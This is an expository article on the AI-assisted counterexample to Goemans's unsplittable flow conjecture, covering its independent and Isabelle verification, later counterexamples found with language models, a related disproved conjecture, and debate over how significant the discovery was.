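These are good reasons to check the network before believing the disproof, but weaker reasons to wait for someone else to check it, since anyone can test the network by direct calculation, as Hajdú himself noted.

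### An independent program

Although the DataCamp author had difficulty rebuilding the network, Koyar Afrasyab reproduced it from Rybin's post and chat within five days of the announcement and tested it with his own program. He describes the test in a research note dated 27 July, which appeared in September as the preprint *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow* (Afrasyab, 2026).

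His program starts from the list of arcs and works out which paths lead from the source to each terminal. It finds six, two per terminal, and then checks all eight ways of choosing one path for each shipment. Finding the paths independently matters because a program that only added up the loads on the six paths from the chat would have confirmed the arithmetic but missed any path the chat had overlooked. Afrasyab recognizes this risk, writing that a valid construction cannot prescribe a few routes and ignore the others that the graph creates.

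The program also calculates with exact fractions. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers such as one third, which can matter when two costs are nearly equal. Rounding hardly matters for Rybin's network, where every load and price is a whole number, but Afrasyab uses the same method for a much larger network of his own, in which the two costs differ by only 1/102. To make sure the checker doesn't simply approve everything, he also made deliberately damaged copies of that larger network, for example with an added bypass, and confirmed that the checker rejects them.

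Afrasyab rightly writes that the refutation follows from the network and the check, not from "the authority or eventual status" of Rybin's post. Any network that passes the check disproves the conjecture, so the refutation would stand even if Rybin never wrote a paper, or if Afrasyab had copied a number wrongly and the copied network still passed.

### The Isabelle proof

Readers who rely on Afrasyab's result still have to trust his code. Ramos and colleagues verified the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle in a document dated 7 August 2026. This leaves readers with less to trust, because Isabelle accepts a theorem only after a small core of its software has checked every logical step from the definitions onwards.

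The Isabelle proof defines the network as nine arcs, each with a start and an end, and then establishes which routes exist. It works backwards from the terminals. No arc leaves a terminal, so a route that reaches one stops there. From $w$ a route can only continue to $t_2$ or $t_3$. From $v$ it can go to $t_1$ or to $w$, where the possibilities are already known, and so on back to the source. The resulting theorem lists all ten sequences of arcs that begin at the source, including the empty one. The six that end at a terminal are the paid and free paths for each shipment. This rules out the missing-path error that ruined the earlier constructions in the chat.

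Isabelle next confirms that the fractional flow delivers every demand and costs 58. It then checks the possible choices of paid and free paths and proves that every routing within the allowance costs at least 60. Goemans's conjecture requires such a routing to exist at a cost of at most 58, so the conjecture fails here.

The full proofs are in *Theory Dinitz_Garg_Goemans_Counterexample*, the source file of the same work. Most are a line or two long and have Isabelle split the statement into cases and simplify each one, roughly as a person would by hand using the table of eight routings.

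Ramos and colleagues also address a small ambiguity in the conjecture, which is whether it allows an excess load of exactly $D$ or only less than $D$. The network is a counterexample to both versions. The Isabelle proof shows that no routing within the allowed cost keeps the excess at or below $D$, so none can keep it strictly below $D$.

The web page for the entry by Ramos and colleagues gives its date as 22 July, the day of Rybin's post, but the document itself is dated August. The earlier date may be the day of submission. Either way, a reporter writing on 23 July could hardly have known about the work, so Life.ru's statement that formal verification was still missing was fair at the time.

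Ramos and colleagues published the proof in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection of Isabelle work that is organised like a scientific journal and describes its submissions as refereed. The entry therefore supplies both things that Life.ru had found missing, although refereeing a formal proof is not the same as judging how much a result matters, as a mathematics journal does.

Until recently, a formal check within weeks would have been remarkable. Lawrence Paulson, the computer scientist who created Isabelle, wrote in 2025 that there were few examples of using proof assistants to verify new work. In July 2026, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz dated their check of Alpöge's function to the day of his announcement. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) mentions that others also posted versions for the proof assistant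 Lean that day. The three have contributed more than thirty entries to the archive in 2026.

AI is probably part of the explanation. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that AI helped them engineer the proofs for Rybin's network. The check still doesn't rely on an AI system's judgment, because Isabelle is not a language model. It applies fixed logical rules and rejects a faulty step whether a person or an AI wrote it.

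### Why a referee matters less here

Peer review matters most for long proofs. A hundred-page proof can fail at any step, and few people are qualified to follow it, so everyone else has to rely on those few. If a language model wrote the proof, reviewers also cannot ask the author what a doubtful passage means.

The OpenAI model's result on Erdős's unit distance conjecture, two months before Rybin's post, was of this kind. In *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, Hulick (2026) reported for *Science News* that the result was correct but strained several norms of mathematics, including how mathematicians check proofs. The result was also a disproof, but Erdős's conjecture concerned how fast a quantity grows as the number of points increases, so no single arrangement of points could refute it. The disproof required an infinite family of arrangements and a long argument about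 all of them.

A single network is enough to disprove Goemans's conjecture, and checking it involves eight routings and three shared arcs. Anyone who adds correctly can do this without knowing how the model arrived at the network. Ge and colleagues could not tell from the public chat transcript how the model chose the final network, and they write that nobody can audit the rigour of its last derivation from the transcript either. That gap would be unacceptable in a proof, but it is harmless in a counterexample, because the network can be right even if all the reasoning that led to it was wrong.

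Afrasyab could test the example networks in his note exhaustively by computer. But his general theorem covers infinitely many networks and has only an ordinary written proof, which he points out nobody has formalised. That proof needs a careful referee far more than Rybin's network does.

A proposed counterexample should also be consistent with what specialists have already proved, and Rybin's network is consistent with two earlier theorems. Skutella had proved the conjecture for demands in which each is a whole multiple of the next smaller one. That result doesn't cover Rybin's network, whose demands include 10 and 15. Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen had proved that doubling the allowance is enough in networks that have no cycles and can be drawn without arcs crossing. Their theorem does apply to Rybin's network, where doubling the allowance to 30 raises the limits on the three shared arcs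 to 54, 44 and 39. Sending everything by the free routes puts 40, 40 and 25 units on those arcs, which is within the limits and costs nothing.

A journal's referees could still usefully search for earlier versions of the same idea, ask for a clearer account of why the example works, and judge its importance. The truth of the result does not depend on that work. In November, Ge and colleagues were still citing Rybin's posts rather than a paper by him, and they accepted without reservation that the conjecture was disproved.

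### Whether Isabelle checked the right statement

Isabelle can guarantee that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions mean what people think they mean. If somebody had defined the allowance wrongly, Isabelle would have verified an irrelevant theorem just as readily. Nikhil Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, a library of formalised research in economics and computation, calls this gap the "translation boundary" and assigns it to people: a language model may write the formal code and Lean may check it, but humans, with a model's help, have to compare the formal statements with the claims in the original paper. (He is not the Naveen Garg of the 1999 theorem.)

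The comparison for Rybin's network is short, but it shows that the final theorem in the Isabelle file is easy to misread. The theorem states that not every "path-flow instance" has a cheap routing within the allowance. In the general definition of an instance, a route is just a label with a set of arcs attached, and the arcs don't have to join up. The definition would therefore allow a made-up example in which a route jumps between two roads with no junction between them, or one that leaves out an inconvenient path. So the final theorem, on its own, is not quite the statement that Goemans's conjecture is false.

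The earlier theorem about routes shows that the six routes in the example are real paths in a real network and that no others exist. A reader needs both theorems to be sure that the Isabelle proof refutes the right conjecture.

The other differences are harmless. Swamy and colleagues, writing before anyone knew of a counterexample, state the conjecture in terms of the total flow on each arc, while Ramos and colleagues start from the amount on each path. The conjecture's conditions on load and cost depend only on the arc totals, so both descriptions give the same test. The Isabelle version also gives each arc a capacity, which the conjecture does not need. Ramos and colleagues set every capacity equal to the fractional load and prove that measuring the allowance from either one gives the same limits. The example's demands are positive, its prices are not negative, and no route can run in a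 circle, so it does not rely on an odd case that Goemans would have wanted to exclude.

Ge and colleagues state the conjecture in the usual terms of network flows and work through the counterexample by hand, without Isabelle. They also get 58 and 60, so the comparison doesn't depend on Ramos and colleagues alone.

By November, Ge and colleagues had listed six further sets of demands, flows and prices that break the conjecture on the same seven vertices, so the disproof no longer depended on Rybin's numbers. In one set, the demands are 9, 7 and 9, the fractional flow costs 125, and the cheapest permitted routing costs 126.

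## What network-flow researchers learned from the counterexample

Researchers had proved several special cases of Goemans's conjecture before July 2026, and those proofs still stand. Rybin's network showed that the general claim is false, but not why it fails or whether such failures are rare or common. By November, researchers had worked out exactly which numbers make the conjecture fail on that network and had built more than 2,500 other networks where it also fails. They had also disproved a second conjecture about the same kind of routing.

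### What specialists had already proved

The conjecture is easiest to prove when all shipments weigh the same, say 10 tonnes. Each arc gets a capacity equal to its fractional load rounded up to the next multiple of 10. When all demands and capacities are multiples of 10, a classical theorem guarantees a cheapest flow whose loads are also multiples of 10, and such a flow breaks up into whole shipments. The fractional flow fits within the same capacities, so this cheapest flow costs no more than the fractional one. Rounding up adds less than 10 tonnes to any arc, which is within the allowance.

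Skutella's 2002 result covers shipments of different weights, as long as each weight divides the next larger one, as with 5, 10 and 20 tonnes. The first stage of the rounding makes all loads multiples of 5 and fixes the routes of the 5-tonne shipments. The second stage rounds what is left to multiples of 10, and the third to multiples of 20. The first stage adds less than 5 tonnes to any arc, the second at most 5 more and the third at most 10 more, so the total increase stays below 20. In a paper for the 2026 ICALP conference, Debgupta, Morell and Skutella also credit Kolliopoulos and Stein with this result.

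Other specialists restricted the network instead of the weights. Majthoub Almoghrabi, Skutella and Warode proved the conjecture for all series-parallel networks, which are built from single arcs by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. *Mathematical Programming* published their paper online on 29 June 2026, 23 days before Rybin's post.

Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen worked on planar acyclic networks, which have no directed cycles and can be drawn without arcs crossing. They split the fractional flow into paths that never cross, numbered the paths in order around the source, and chose one path per terminal by solving a balancing problem. Without costs, this keeps the load on every arc at most $D$ above or below the fractional load. With costs, they needed an allowance of $2D$. The journal version of their paper appeared online on 22 July, the same day as Rybin's counterexample.

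In the earlier version of the paper, Traub and colleagues called their theorem "a further positive sign" for the conjecture. This was reasonable, since the conjecture had held in every special case settled by then. But Rybin's network is planar and acyclic, so the exact conjecture fails on the same class of networks that had seemed encouraging.

### Four points and six links

To see that the network is planar, ignore the directions of its arcs. Each terminal touches exactly two arcs, so one can remove the terminal and merge its two arcs into a single link:

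- Removing $t_1$ links $s$ with $v$.
- Removing $t_2$ links $s$ with $w$.
- Removing $t_3$ links $u$ with $w$.

The three remaining arcs link $s$ with $u$, $u$ with $v$, and $v$ with $w$. That makes six links, one for every pair among the four points $s$, $u$, $v$ and $w$, so the result is the complete graph on four points, $K_4$. It can easily be drawn without crossings by placing three of the points at the corners of a triangle and the fourth inside. Putting the terminals back on their links creates no crossings, so Rybin's network is planar too. Afrasyab made the same observation in his note of 27 July, and his program confirms it.

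Rybin's first prompt asked for a counterexample to the "general (non-planar) case" of the conjecture. The model returned a planar one, which disproves the conjecture for planar graphs as well.

Traub and colleagues proved that on planar acyclic networks, an unsplittable flow can always keep every load within $D$ of the fractional load, above or below. This bound can fail only when the flow must also cost no more than the fractional one.

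$K_4$ is also the reason the series-parallel theorem does not cover Rybin's network. By a standard result in graph theory, a series-parallel network never contains $K_4$, even with extra points along its links. Rybin's counterexample rules out extending the theorem, published in June, to all planar acyclic networks, which would otherwise have been a natural next step.

### From a tree to Rybin's network

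Ge and colleagues ask why this arrangement of arcs gives a counterexample. They first delete the three arcs with nonzero cost, which leaves an arborescence, a tree whose arcs all point away from the source. It consists of the chain $s \to u \to v \to w$, with $t_1$ hanging from $v$ and the other two terminals from $w$. An arborescence has only one path from the source to each terminal, so every fractional flow on it is already unsplittable and the conjecture can't fail.

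They then add shortcuts, which are arcs that run directly to a terminal from an earlier point on its path and skip at least one point in between. Each terminal may receive at most one shortcut, so it has at most two paths, the original tree path and the one that uses the shortcut. In Rybin's network, the tree paths have zero cost and the shortcuts are the arcs with positive cost.

The conjecture holds for a network with a single shortcut because only one shipment has two possible paths, both paths stay within the allowance, and the fractional flow is a weighted average of the two resulting routings.

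With two shortcuts, the two shipments may clash, meaning that they overload an arc if both take their tree paths. Suppose the fractional flow sends a share $\alpha_1$ of the first shipment and $\alpha_2$ of the second through the tree, and let the first be at least as heavy as the second. A clash means that $d_1 + d_2$ exceeds $\alpha_1 d_1 + \alpha_2 d_2 + D$, and it follows that

$$(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\,d_2 \;\le\; \alpha_1 d_1+\alpha_2 d_2 \;<\; d_1+d_2-D \;\le\; d_2 .$$

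So if two shipments clash, their tree shares add up to less than 1. The fractional flow is then a weighted average of three permitted routings, in which the first shipment, the second shipment or neither takes its tree path. The weights are $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2$, respectively. If the shipments don't clash, all four combinations of paths are permitted and also average to the fractional flow, so the conjecture holds in both cases.

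This argument can fail for three shipments. If every pair clashes, at most one of the three can use its tree path, and each pair of shares adds up to less than 1, but all three shares can add up to more than 1. For example, shares of 0.4 each add up to 0.8 in pairs and 1.2 in total. No average of permitted routings can match that total, because each routing sends at most one shipment along its tree path. If only two of the three pairs clash, the fractional flow is always an average of permitted routings, so a counterexample of this kind needs all three pairs to clash.

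There are 18 ways to give each terminal one shortcut in this tree, or 12 if $t_2$ and $t_3$, which hang from the same point, are treated as interchangeable. Ge and colleagues prove that only Rybin's arrangement can produce a counterexample. In six of the other 11, $t_1$ and $t_3$ can never clash. In the remaining five, all three pairs can clash, but only when the fractional flow sends so little through the tree that the three shares add up to less than 1. In Rybin's arrangement, each shortcut bypasses a different stretch of the chain, so each pair can clash on a different arc.

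The proof of uniqueness applies only to this tree, which Ge and colleagues chose by working backwards from the known answer. Other trees lead to other counterexamples.

### The geometry and the exact conditions

To treat larger networks in the same way, Ge and colleagues represent the clashes geometrically. They describe each unsplittable flow by a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each shipment that takes its tree path. In Rybin's network, the four permitted routings become the points $(0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. They call the convex hull of the permitted points, which is the set of all their weighted averages, the conflict polytope. For Rybin's network, it is a solid with four corners.

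The fractional flow also corresponds to a point, whose coordinates are its tree shares $(\tfrac13, \tfrac25, \tfrac13)$. These add up to 16/15, so the point lies just outside the face of the solid where the coordinates add up to 1. A plane can always separate such a point from the solid, and the tilt of the plane determines a set of prices that makes every permitted routing too expensive. The search for a counterexample can therefore leave the prices until last.

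For Rybin's network, Ge and colleagues reduce the test to four inequalities, which are easiest to read in terms of the goods that pay. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the amounts that the fractional flow sends to the three terminals by their paid paths, and $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ the amounts it sends by their free paths. Some set of prices gives a counterexample exactly when

$$\begin{aligned}
p_1+p_2 &> D,\\
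p_2+p_3 &> D,\\
p_1+p_3-q_2 &> D,\\
\frac{q_1}{d_1}+\frac{q_2}{d_2}+\frac{q_3}{d_3} &> 1.
\end{aligned}$$

The first three inequalities make the pairs clash, on $s \to u$, $v \to w$ and $u \to v$ respectively. If both shipments in a pair switch entirely to their free paths, the goods that had been on their costly paths add to the load on the arc where the pair clashes. The third inequality also subtracts the goods for $t_2$ that had used $u \to v$ on their free path, because that whole shipment now takes its costly path. The fourth inequality puts the fractional flow outside the polytope. With Rybin's numbers, the left side of each of the first three inequalities is 16, one more than the allowance of 15.

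Ge and colleagues also work out which shipments can appear in a counterexample on this network. The smallest must go to $t_2$ and weigh less than the largest but more than half as much. The third must be fairly close to the largest in weight. If the largest weighs 15 and the smallest 10, as in Rybin's example, the third must weigh more than 12. They estimate that all the restrictions together, including those on prices, leave about one in 1.2 million of the possible settings.

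GPT-5.6 Pro used these conditions to produce the six further examples on the same network. One of them has three different demands, 15, 12 and 16. The fractional flow sends 3, 7 and 4 units by the free paths, and the paid arcs cost 3, 4 and 3 per unit. The fractional cost is therefore

$$3\times 12 + 4\times 5 + 3\times 12 = 92 .$$

The three shipments have full costs of 45, 48 and 48. Sending any two at zero cost exceeds the permitted limit, again by one unit, so only one can be sent at zero cost. The minimum cost of a permitted routing is therefore 45 + 48 = 93.

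The conditions can also show how much larger the allowance would have to be. Rybin's numbers stop being a counterexample when the allowance rises from 15 to 16, but other numbers on the same network withstand a proportionally larger increase. With demands of 80, 60 and 80, free amounts of 20, 31 and 20, and prices of 3, 4 and 3, the fractional flow costs 476. If each arc may exceed its fractional load by 88, which is 10 per cent more than the largest shipment, the arc $s \to u$ can carry 219 units, but it would have to carry 220 if the first two shipments went free. Each of the other two pairs would also exceed a limit by one unit, so the cheapest permitted routing costs 480.

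Reducing the 31 towards 30 moves the allowance at which the example fails towards 90, which is 9/8 of the largest shipment, $D$. Every version of the conjecture with an allowance below $\tfrac98 D$ is therefore false, even for planar acyclic networks. Traub and colleagues proved that $2D$ is enough for those networks, so the smallest allowance that always works is between $\tfrac98 D$ and $2D$.

### Counterexamples on other networks

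Ge and colleagues next tested whether their method works on networks other than Rybin's. They gave GPT-5.6 Pro their structural theory and a series of tasks, and let it run Python code. In one other conversation, they gave it only the problem statement and Rybin's example.

| Task | Theory supplied | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers for Rybin's network | yes | about 25 minutes | Six counterexamples |
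| A "genuinely different" network | yes | about 75 minutes | Four terminals, with Rybin's network inside it; costs 125 and 126 |
| A network that does not contain Rybin's | yes | about 50 minutes | Nine vertices, four terminals; costs 1559 and 1560 |
| The same task in a new conversation | yes | not stated | Twelve vertices, five terminals; costs 71/24 and 3 |
| The same task without the theory | no | limit of 75 minutes | Rybin's network with one extra vertex; costs 58 and 60 |
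| As many starting trees as possible | yes | about 62 minutes | Counterexamples from 94 tree shapes |

In the second task, the model followed its instructions literally. It found a valid counterexample that uses every arc and every terminal, but deleting one terminal and simplifying the leftover vertex gives Rybin's network. Ge and colleagues then specified in the prompt that the answer must not contain that network, even in a modified form like this one.

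The nine-vertex answer to the stricter prompt is new in a more interesting way. Its source has only two outgoing arcs, while Rybin's has three. The prompt's test for a hidden copy allows deleting parts of the network and replacing a junction that has one arc in and one arc out with a single arc. Neither step can give the source an extra arc, so the new network can't contain a copy of Rybin's. It also has no triangle of clashes. The demands are 13, 12, 10 and 13. The fourth shipment clashes with the first and the third, and the first three together overload an arc, although any two of them fit. At most two of the four shipments can therefore travel free. The fractional flow sends free shares of 3/13, 11/12, 7/10 and 2/13, which add up to 1561/780, or 1/780 more than 2. Each paid shipment costs 780, so this excess makes the fractional flow cheaper by 1.

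Without the theory, the model produced much less. It inserted one vertex between the source and the first two terminals and reused Rybin's demands, flows and prices. This answer passed the test in the prompt because the source had two outgoing arcs, but merging the new vertex back into the source recovers Rybin's network exactly. Ge and colleagues conclude that the model may have difficulty moving beyond the known example without a framework for its search.

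That is plausible, but the comparison is small. They report one such run in detail, and its prompt set a time limit and told the model to use only the attached material. Even with the theory, the model's first attempt at a different network extended Rybin's. The theory probably helped, but measuring how much would take several more runs of each kind.

The last experiment gives much stronger evidence about the conjecture itself. Ge and colleagues asked the model to fix a tree first, then add shortcuts and choose numbers. The model considered trees with three to five terminals and at most twelve vertices, with one shortcut for each terminal, and listed 10,045 starting arrangements. Many lead to the same set of possible clashes, so the model could sort them into 572 patterns and search for suitable numbers once per pattern.

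It found counterexamples for 326 of the patterns, which cover 2,535 of the starting arrangements and 94 tree shapes, including the tree in Rybin's network. A separate program then rebuilt each network and checked all 77,584 routings with exact arithmetic.

| Terminals | Patterns examined | Patterns with a counterexample | Tree shapes with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 39 | 19 | 24 |
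| 5 | 528 | 306 | 67 |

The only pattern with three terminals that allows a counterexample is Rybin's triangle of clashes. With five terminals, more than half of the patterns allow one, and the real proportion may be higher because the model could not try every possible set of numbers. Networks that can disprove Goemans's conjecture are therefore common even at small sizes, although each needs carefully chosen numbers.

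### Which conflicts a network can encode

Rybin's network enforces the rule that at most one of three shipments may travel free. In his July note, Afrasyab asked which other rules of this kind a network can enforce using only the loads on its arcs.

His main theorem is that it can enforce almost any rule about which shipments may travel free together. The only requirements are that each shipment may travel free on its own, and that if a group may travel free together, so may any smaller group within it. Mathematicians call such a rule a loopless independence system.

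The proof adds a helper shipment for each forbidden combination. Suppose that $A$, $B$ and $C$ must not all travel free together, although any two of them may. Every shipment, including the helper, weighs 1 unit. Every route to the helper's terminal ends by crossing a special arc on the free path of $A$, $B$ or $C$. If all three travel free, the helper has to share one of these arcs with another shipment, which gives a load of 2. The fractional flow puts 1/4 + 1/3 of a unit on each special arc, so the limit is about 1.58 and the routing is forbidden. If one of the three takes a path with a cost instead, its special arc is empty and the helper can use it.

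The difficult part is making sure that no shipment can avoid a conflict by combining the beginning of one route with the end of another. The model's earlier attempts in Rybin's chat failed this way. Afrasyab's construction prevents this because a detour can add special arcs to the helper's route but cannot skip the last one.

He then applied the idea to rings of five, seven or more shipments, which extend Rybin's triangle. Each shipment clashes with its two neighbours, so in a ring of five at most two can travel free. These rings are weaker counterexamples than Rybin's network. In the five-shipment example, every permitted routing costs too much only while the allowance stays below 79/120 of $D$, or about two thirds. Above that, the helper shipments can switch to free routes, which saves enough to bring the total below the fractional cost. As the rings get longer, the best allowance this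 family can reach falls towards half of $D$.

Afrasyab writes that his theorem is no stronger a refutation than Rybin's and that the basic idea of encoding conflicts this way may already be folklore among specialists. The theorem is still useful because it shows that almost any pattern of conflicts is available to someone building a counterexample. It remains hard to close off every low-cost detour when the allowance is a full $D$ or more.

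### A second conjecture fails

Rybin's result also left open a related conjecture, which Sarah Morell and Martin Skutella had published in 2022. Their conjecture ignores cost but limits the loads more tightly. It states that in any acyclic network, some unsplittable flow keeps the load on every arc within $D$ of its fractional load, above or below.

This also mattered for costs, because in October 2025 Swamy and colleagues proved that the Morell–Skutella conjecture would imply a version of Goemans's conjecture with an allowance of $2D$. Their method first moves from the given fractional flow to the cheapest one whose loads all lie within $D$ of it, and then makes that flow unsplittable. Each step changes a load by at most $D$. They show that the saving in the first step always covers any extra cost in the second. The 1999 theorem can't replace the Morell–Skutella conjecture in this argument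 because it limits only how far a load can rise, not how far it can fall.

In August 2026, four specialists disproved the Morell–Skutella conjecture too. In *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy*, Bérczi, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention Rybin's result in half a sentence, as an established fact, and credit it to Rybin "assisted by AI". They then give their own counterexample, a network with several identical sections and one more large shipment than sections. Each large shipment must pass through a section, so two must share one. They show that, as a result, the load on some arc is always too far above or below its fractional value.

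The smallest version of the network has four sections and 17 shipments, the largest of which weighs 32. In every unsplittable flow, the load on at least one arc differs from its load in the fractional flow by at least 33. In larger versions, the ratio of this difference to the largest shipment approaches 9/8. The network cannot be planar, because Traub and colleagues had proved the Morell–Skutella conjecture for planar acyclic networks. Goemans's conjecture, however, fails even on a planar network with only three shipments.

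Two of the four, Siyue Liu and Victor Reis, also refuted their own conjecture about jobs that arrive one after another and must each go to a single machine. A fractional plan divides the jobs among the machines. They had conjectured that the jobs can always be assigned so that every machine's running total differs from the plan's by at most the size of the largest job. In the smallest counterexample, the largest job has size 43, but every assignment makes some machine's total differ from the plan's by at least 44 at some point.

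Bérczi and colleagues also used AI models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5), and they report that AI first discovered both counterexamples. The researchers then simplified the arguments, and checked and rewrote every proof.

The theorem of Swamy and colleagues remains correct, but nobody can now use it to reach $2D$ by proving the Morell–Skutella conjecture. A weaker version of that approach might still work. Bérczi and colleagues ask whether there is always an unsplittable flow whose loads are within $2D$ of the fractional ones, above or below. If so, each of Swamy and colleagues' two steps would change any load by at most $2D$, and Goemans's cost guarantee would hold in every network with an allowance of $4D$.

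## Whether finding it was a major feat or a lucky search

Nobody had found a counterexample to Goemans's conjecture before July 2026, although Rybin's has only seven vertices and no shipment heavier than 15. By November, researchers could produce thousands. Some people who read Rybin's chat concluded that a general-purpose chatbot had settled a question that specialists had failed to answer, after a user told it little more than to keep going. Others suspected that the specialists had never searched properly, and that an ordinary computer program could have found a counterexample years earlier.

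### A breakthrough on request

Rybin thought the result mattered. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a thread on the forum Tildes, skybrian quotes a follow-up in which Rybin conceded that counterexamples to old conjectures were becoming a meme. But Rybin wrote that he had really cared about this problem and had spent many weeks, some time ago, trying both to prove and to disprove the conjecture. He believed that almost all experts on network flows had thought about it too. That is hard to weigh, since they could have spent an hour on it or a year, but it fits the published record, in which specialists had written that even a much weaker version would probably be a breakthrough.

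Zucker was more impressed by how little Rybin had contributed to the chat. He thought Rybin needed no meaningful knowledge from his doctorate, except perhaps to know the problem was worth asking about. Anyone who could pay for enough computing could try the same prompts on every open problem in mathematics.

Zucker's second example is a graph theory conjecture that had been open for about 22 years. The day after Rybin's post, Matty Hempstead, a computer science graduate in Australia, announced that GPT-5.6 Pro had refuted it. Hempstead had never heard of the conjecture. He had given the model a link to a list of conjectures, told it to pick an unsolved one and find a counterexample, and gone for a nap.

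Even so, Zucker did not think AI had overtaken mathematicians in general. He called these results a rather specific kind of breakthrough, valuable and easy to verify, but "not the stuff of new mathematical paradigms".

In *Brute intelligence*, Benn Stancil compared Rybin's chat with one that Terence Tao had published about the Jacobian counterexample. Tao's questions are long and technical, while Stancil wrote that Rybin's could have come from a five-year-old who keeps asking why. Stancil still thought the model had done more than try every possibility. He used "brute intelligence" to describe an AI system making many educated guesses, testing them, adjusting and carrying on, as if a million scientists were working on the same question.

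A reply on X, which skybrian also quoted, summarized the chat as a user demanding a breakthrough, a model repeatedly replying that it had none, and a final request to imagine that it had solved the problem anyway. This describes Rybin's side of the chat with little exaggeration.

Rybin's prompts gave the model two pieces of guidance. The first was to look for a counterexample, which spared it from spending hours trying to prove a false conjecture. Rybin was partly guessing, because after weeks of work he apparently still didn't know whether the conjecture was true. The second was that the counterexample should be for the "non-planar" case, which didn't help, since the network the model found is planar. Zucker was therefore right that the prompts contained almost no expertise. That makes the model's result look more impressive, but it leaves open how hard the task was.

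### Small enough to have turned up earlier

Rybin also announced the result on LinkedIn. According to Ge and colleagues, some people there asked whether a deterministic procedure, meaning an ordinary program with fixed rules, could have searched more efficiently than a chatbot. Others asked why nobody had found such a small example before.

These were good questions. A computer can test eight routings almost instantly, and graph theorists have long searched for counterexamples by generating all networks up to a certain size and checking each one, so it is natural to wonder whether anybody had tried that on this conjecture.

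Conventional search has also outperformed machine learning at refuting conjectures. Adam Zsolt Wagner refuted several graph theory conjectures with reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, and each refutation took hours or days. Other researchers later refuted two of the same conjectures in one second with conventional search algorithms, showing that a neural network was not needed.

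Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, heard a harsher version of this view over lunch there on 14 July, a week before Rybin's post. The conversation was about a different problem, a 60-year-old question by Alexander Grothendieck, an influential twentieth-century mathematician, which an AI model had just answered with a counterexample. In the article that skybrian quotes, Buzzard recalls that a colleague took the ease of finding the counterexample as a sign that people had not spent enough time on the question. Buzzard thought the colleague was in denial, but did not tell him that he himself had once worked hard on it for a week.

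The colleague's argument is hasty, because people judge how easy a counterexample was to find after they have seen it, when they no longer have to choose among all the places it might have been. But Buzzard's week is weak evidence that a whole field had tried. Rybin's many weeks are better evidence of serious effort on Goemans's conjecture, but they are also only one person's work.

Andrew Blumberg, the Columbia mathematician who had commented on the Jacobian result, was calmer. In remarks quoted by Stancil, he said the discovery had not changed his view of what AI can do. If a concise counterexample exists and people have missed it "because it’s a pain to search through all this stuff", he expected AI to find it. Blumberg was talking about polynomials, but his description seems to fit Rybin's network too. It also partly reconciles the two views, since a search can be tedious, well within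 human ability and still undone after 26 years.

In *Counterexample Machines*, an essay dated the day of Rybin's post, Chavez Calva (2026) argues that such searches suit language models because a model can fluently propose candidates by recombining known ideas, and a computer can check each one with little computation. The essay discusses Rybin's network as a second example after the Jacobian conjecture, but warns against treating a single success as a general method. It mistakenly describes the allowance as "a factor of 15", when 15 is the amount added to each load. If every arc could carry 15 times its fractional load, all three shipments could travel at no cost and the network would not be a counterexample.

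### Five hours and 24 minutes

The chat is better evidence than most of the reactions to it. Ge and colleagues reproduce Rybin's prompts and report that ChatGPT reasoned for about 53, 89, 94 and 88 minutes in response to successive prompts, or about 5 hours and 24 minutes in total.

In the first prompt, Rybin asked for a structured counterexample and told the model "You should do a breakthrough". The model started by designing small modules to connect into a complete network.

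It also devised an exact test for the candidates, which checked whether the fractional loads were a weighted average of the permitted unsplittable ones. This is much better than trying one set of prices after another, because it covers all possible prices at once.

The model reported testing 7,248 small networks arranged in layers and another 378 larger ones, generated at random without cycles. None of them worked.

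The modules failed because connecting them created extra paths. Suppose one module sends a shipment through a junction onto a crowded free road, while a neighbouring module has an uncrowded free road out of the same junction. If the two roads meet again further on, the shipment can switch to the uncrowded one, which removes the conflict that looked unavoidable inside the first module.

After 53 minutes, Rybin had partial results but no counterexample. His second prompt asked the model to continue and find a "complete unconditional" one, and his third asked for a clear strategy based on a deeper understanding of the problem. These two rounds took just over three hours and also produced no counterexample.

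The model proved that no counterexample can have equal demands, whatever the network. Specialists already knew this, since it follows from the classical theorem about rounding flows. The model also worked out why a construction it had tried with two terminals could not succeed. Ge and colleagues think these findings pointed towards a network in which several shipments of different sizes interact, although the findings did not prove that such a network existed.

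The model deserves credit for not presenting an incomplete construction as the answer in any of these rounds. Rybin could see that the work was unfinished and only had to ask for more. If the first answer had been a confident false counterexample, the chat would have looked much less like a child asking why, because he would have had to find the error himself.

The fourth prompt said there had been enough partial results and told the model to finish. After 88 minutes, the model produced the seven-vertex network.

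The public chat does not show how the model chose that arrangement of arcs, which is the step where luck would have mattered most. Ge and colleagues suggest that repeated failures had gradually narrowed the range of plausible designs, but they present this as one interpretation. The model might instead have found the network in another batch of random candidates.

### How symmetry shortened the search

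The rest of the final answer is easier to follow. A network with three terminals still needs three demands, three ways of dividing them and a set of prices. The model simplified this by treating $t_1$ and $t_3$ alike. It gave both a demand of 1 and sent the same share $r$ of each by the free path. For $t_2$, it used a smaller demand $\beta$ and a free share $q$. Only three numbers were left to choose, and the model stated three conditions for a counterexample:

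$$\beta(1-q) > r, \qquad 2r+\beta q < 1, \qquad 2r+q > 1.$$

The first condition prevents $t_2$ from sharing the free roads with either of the other two shipments. The second prevents $t_1$ and $t_3$ from both travelling free. The third makes the free shares add up to more than one whole shipment.

These inequalities also show why the earlier result about equal demands was useful. If $\beta$ were 1, the second condition would require $2r + q < 1$ and the third would require $2r + q > 1$. Making $t_2$'s shipment smaller than the others removes the contradiction.

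Rybin's example has $\beta = \tfrac23$, $r = \tfrac13$ and $q = \tfrac25$. The three conditions then read

$$\tfrac25 > \tfrac13, \qquad \tfrac{14}{15} < 1, \qquad \tfrac{16}{15} > 1,$$

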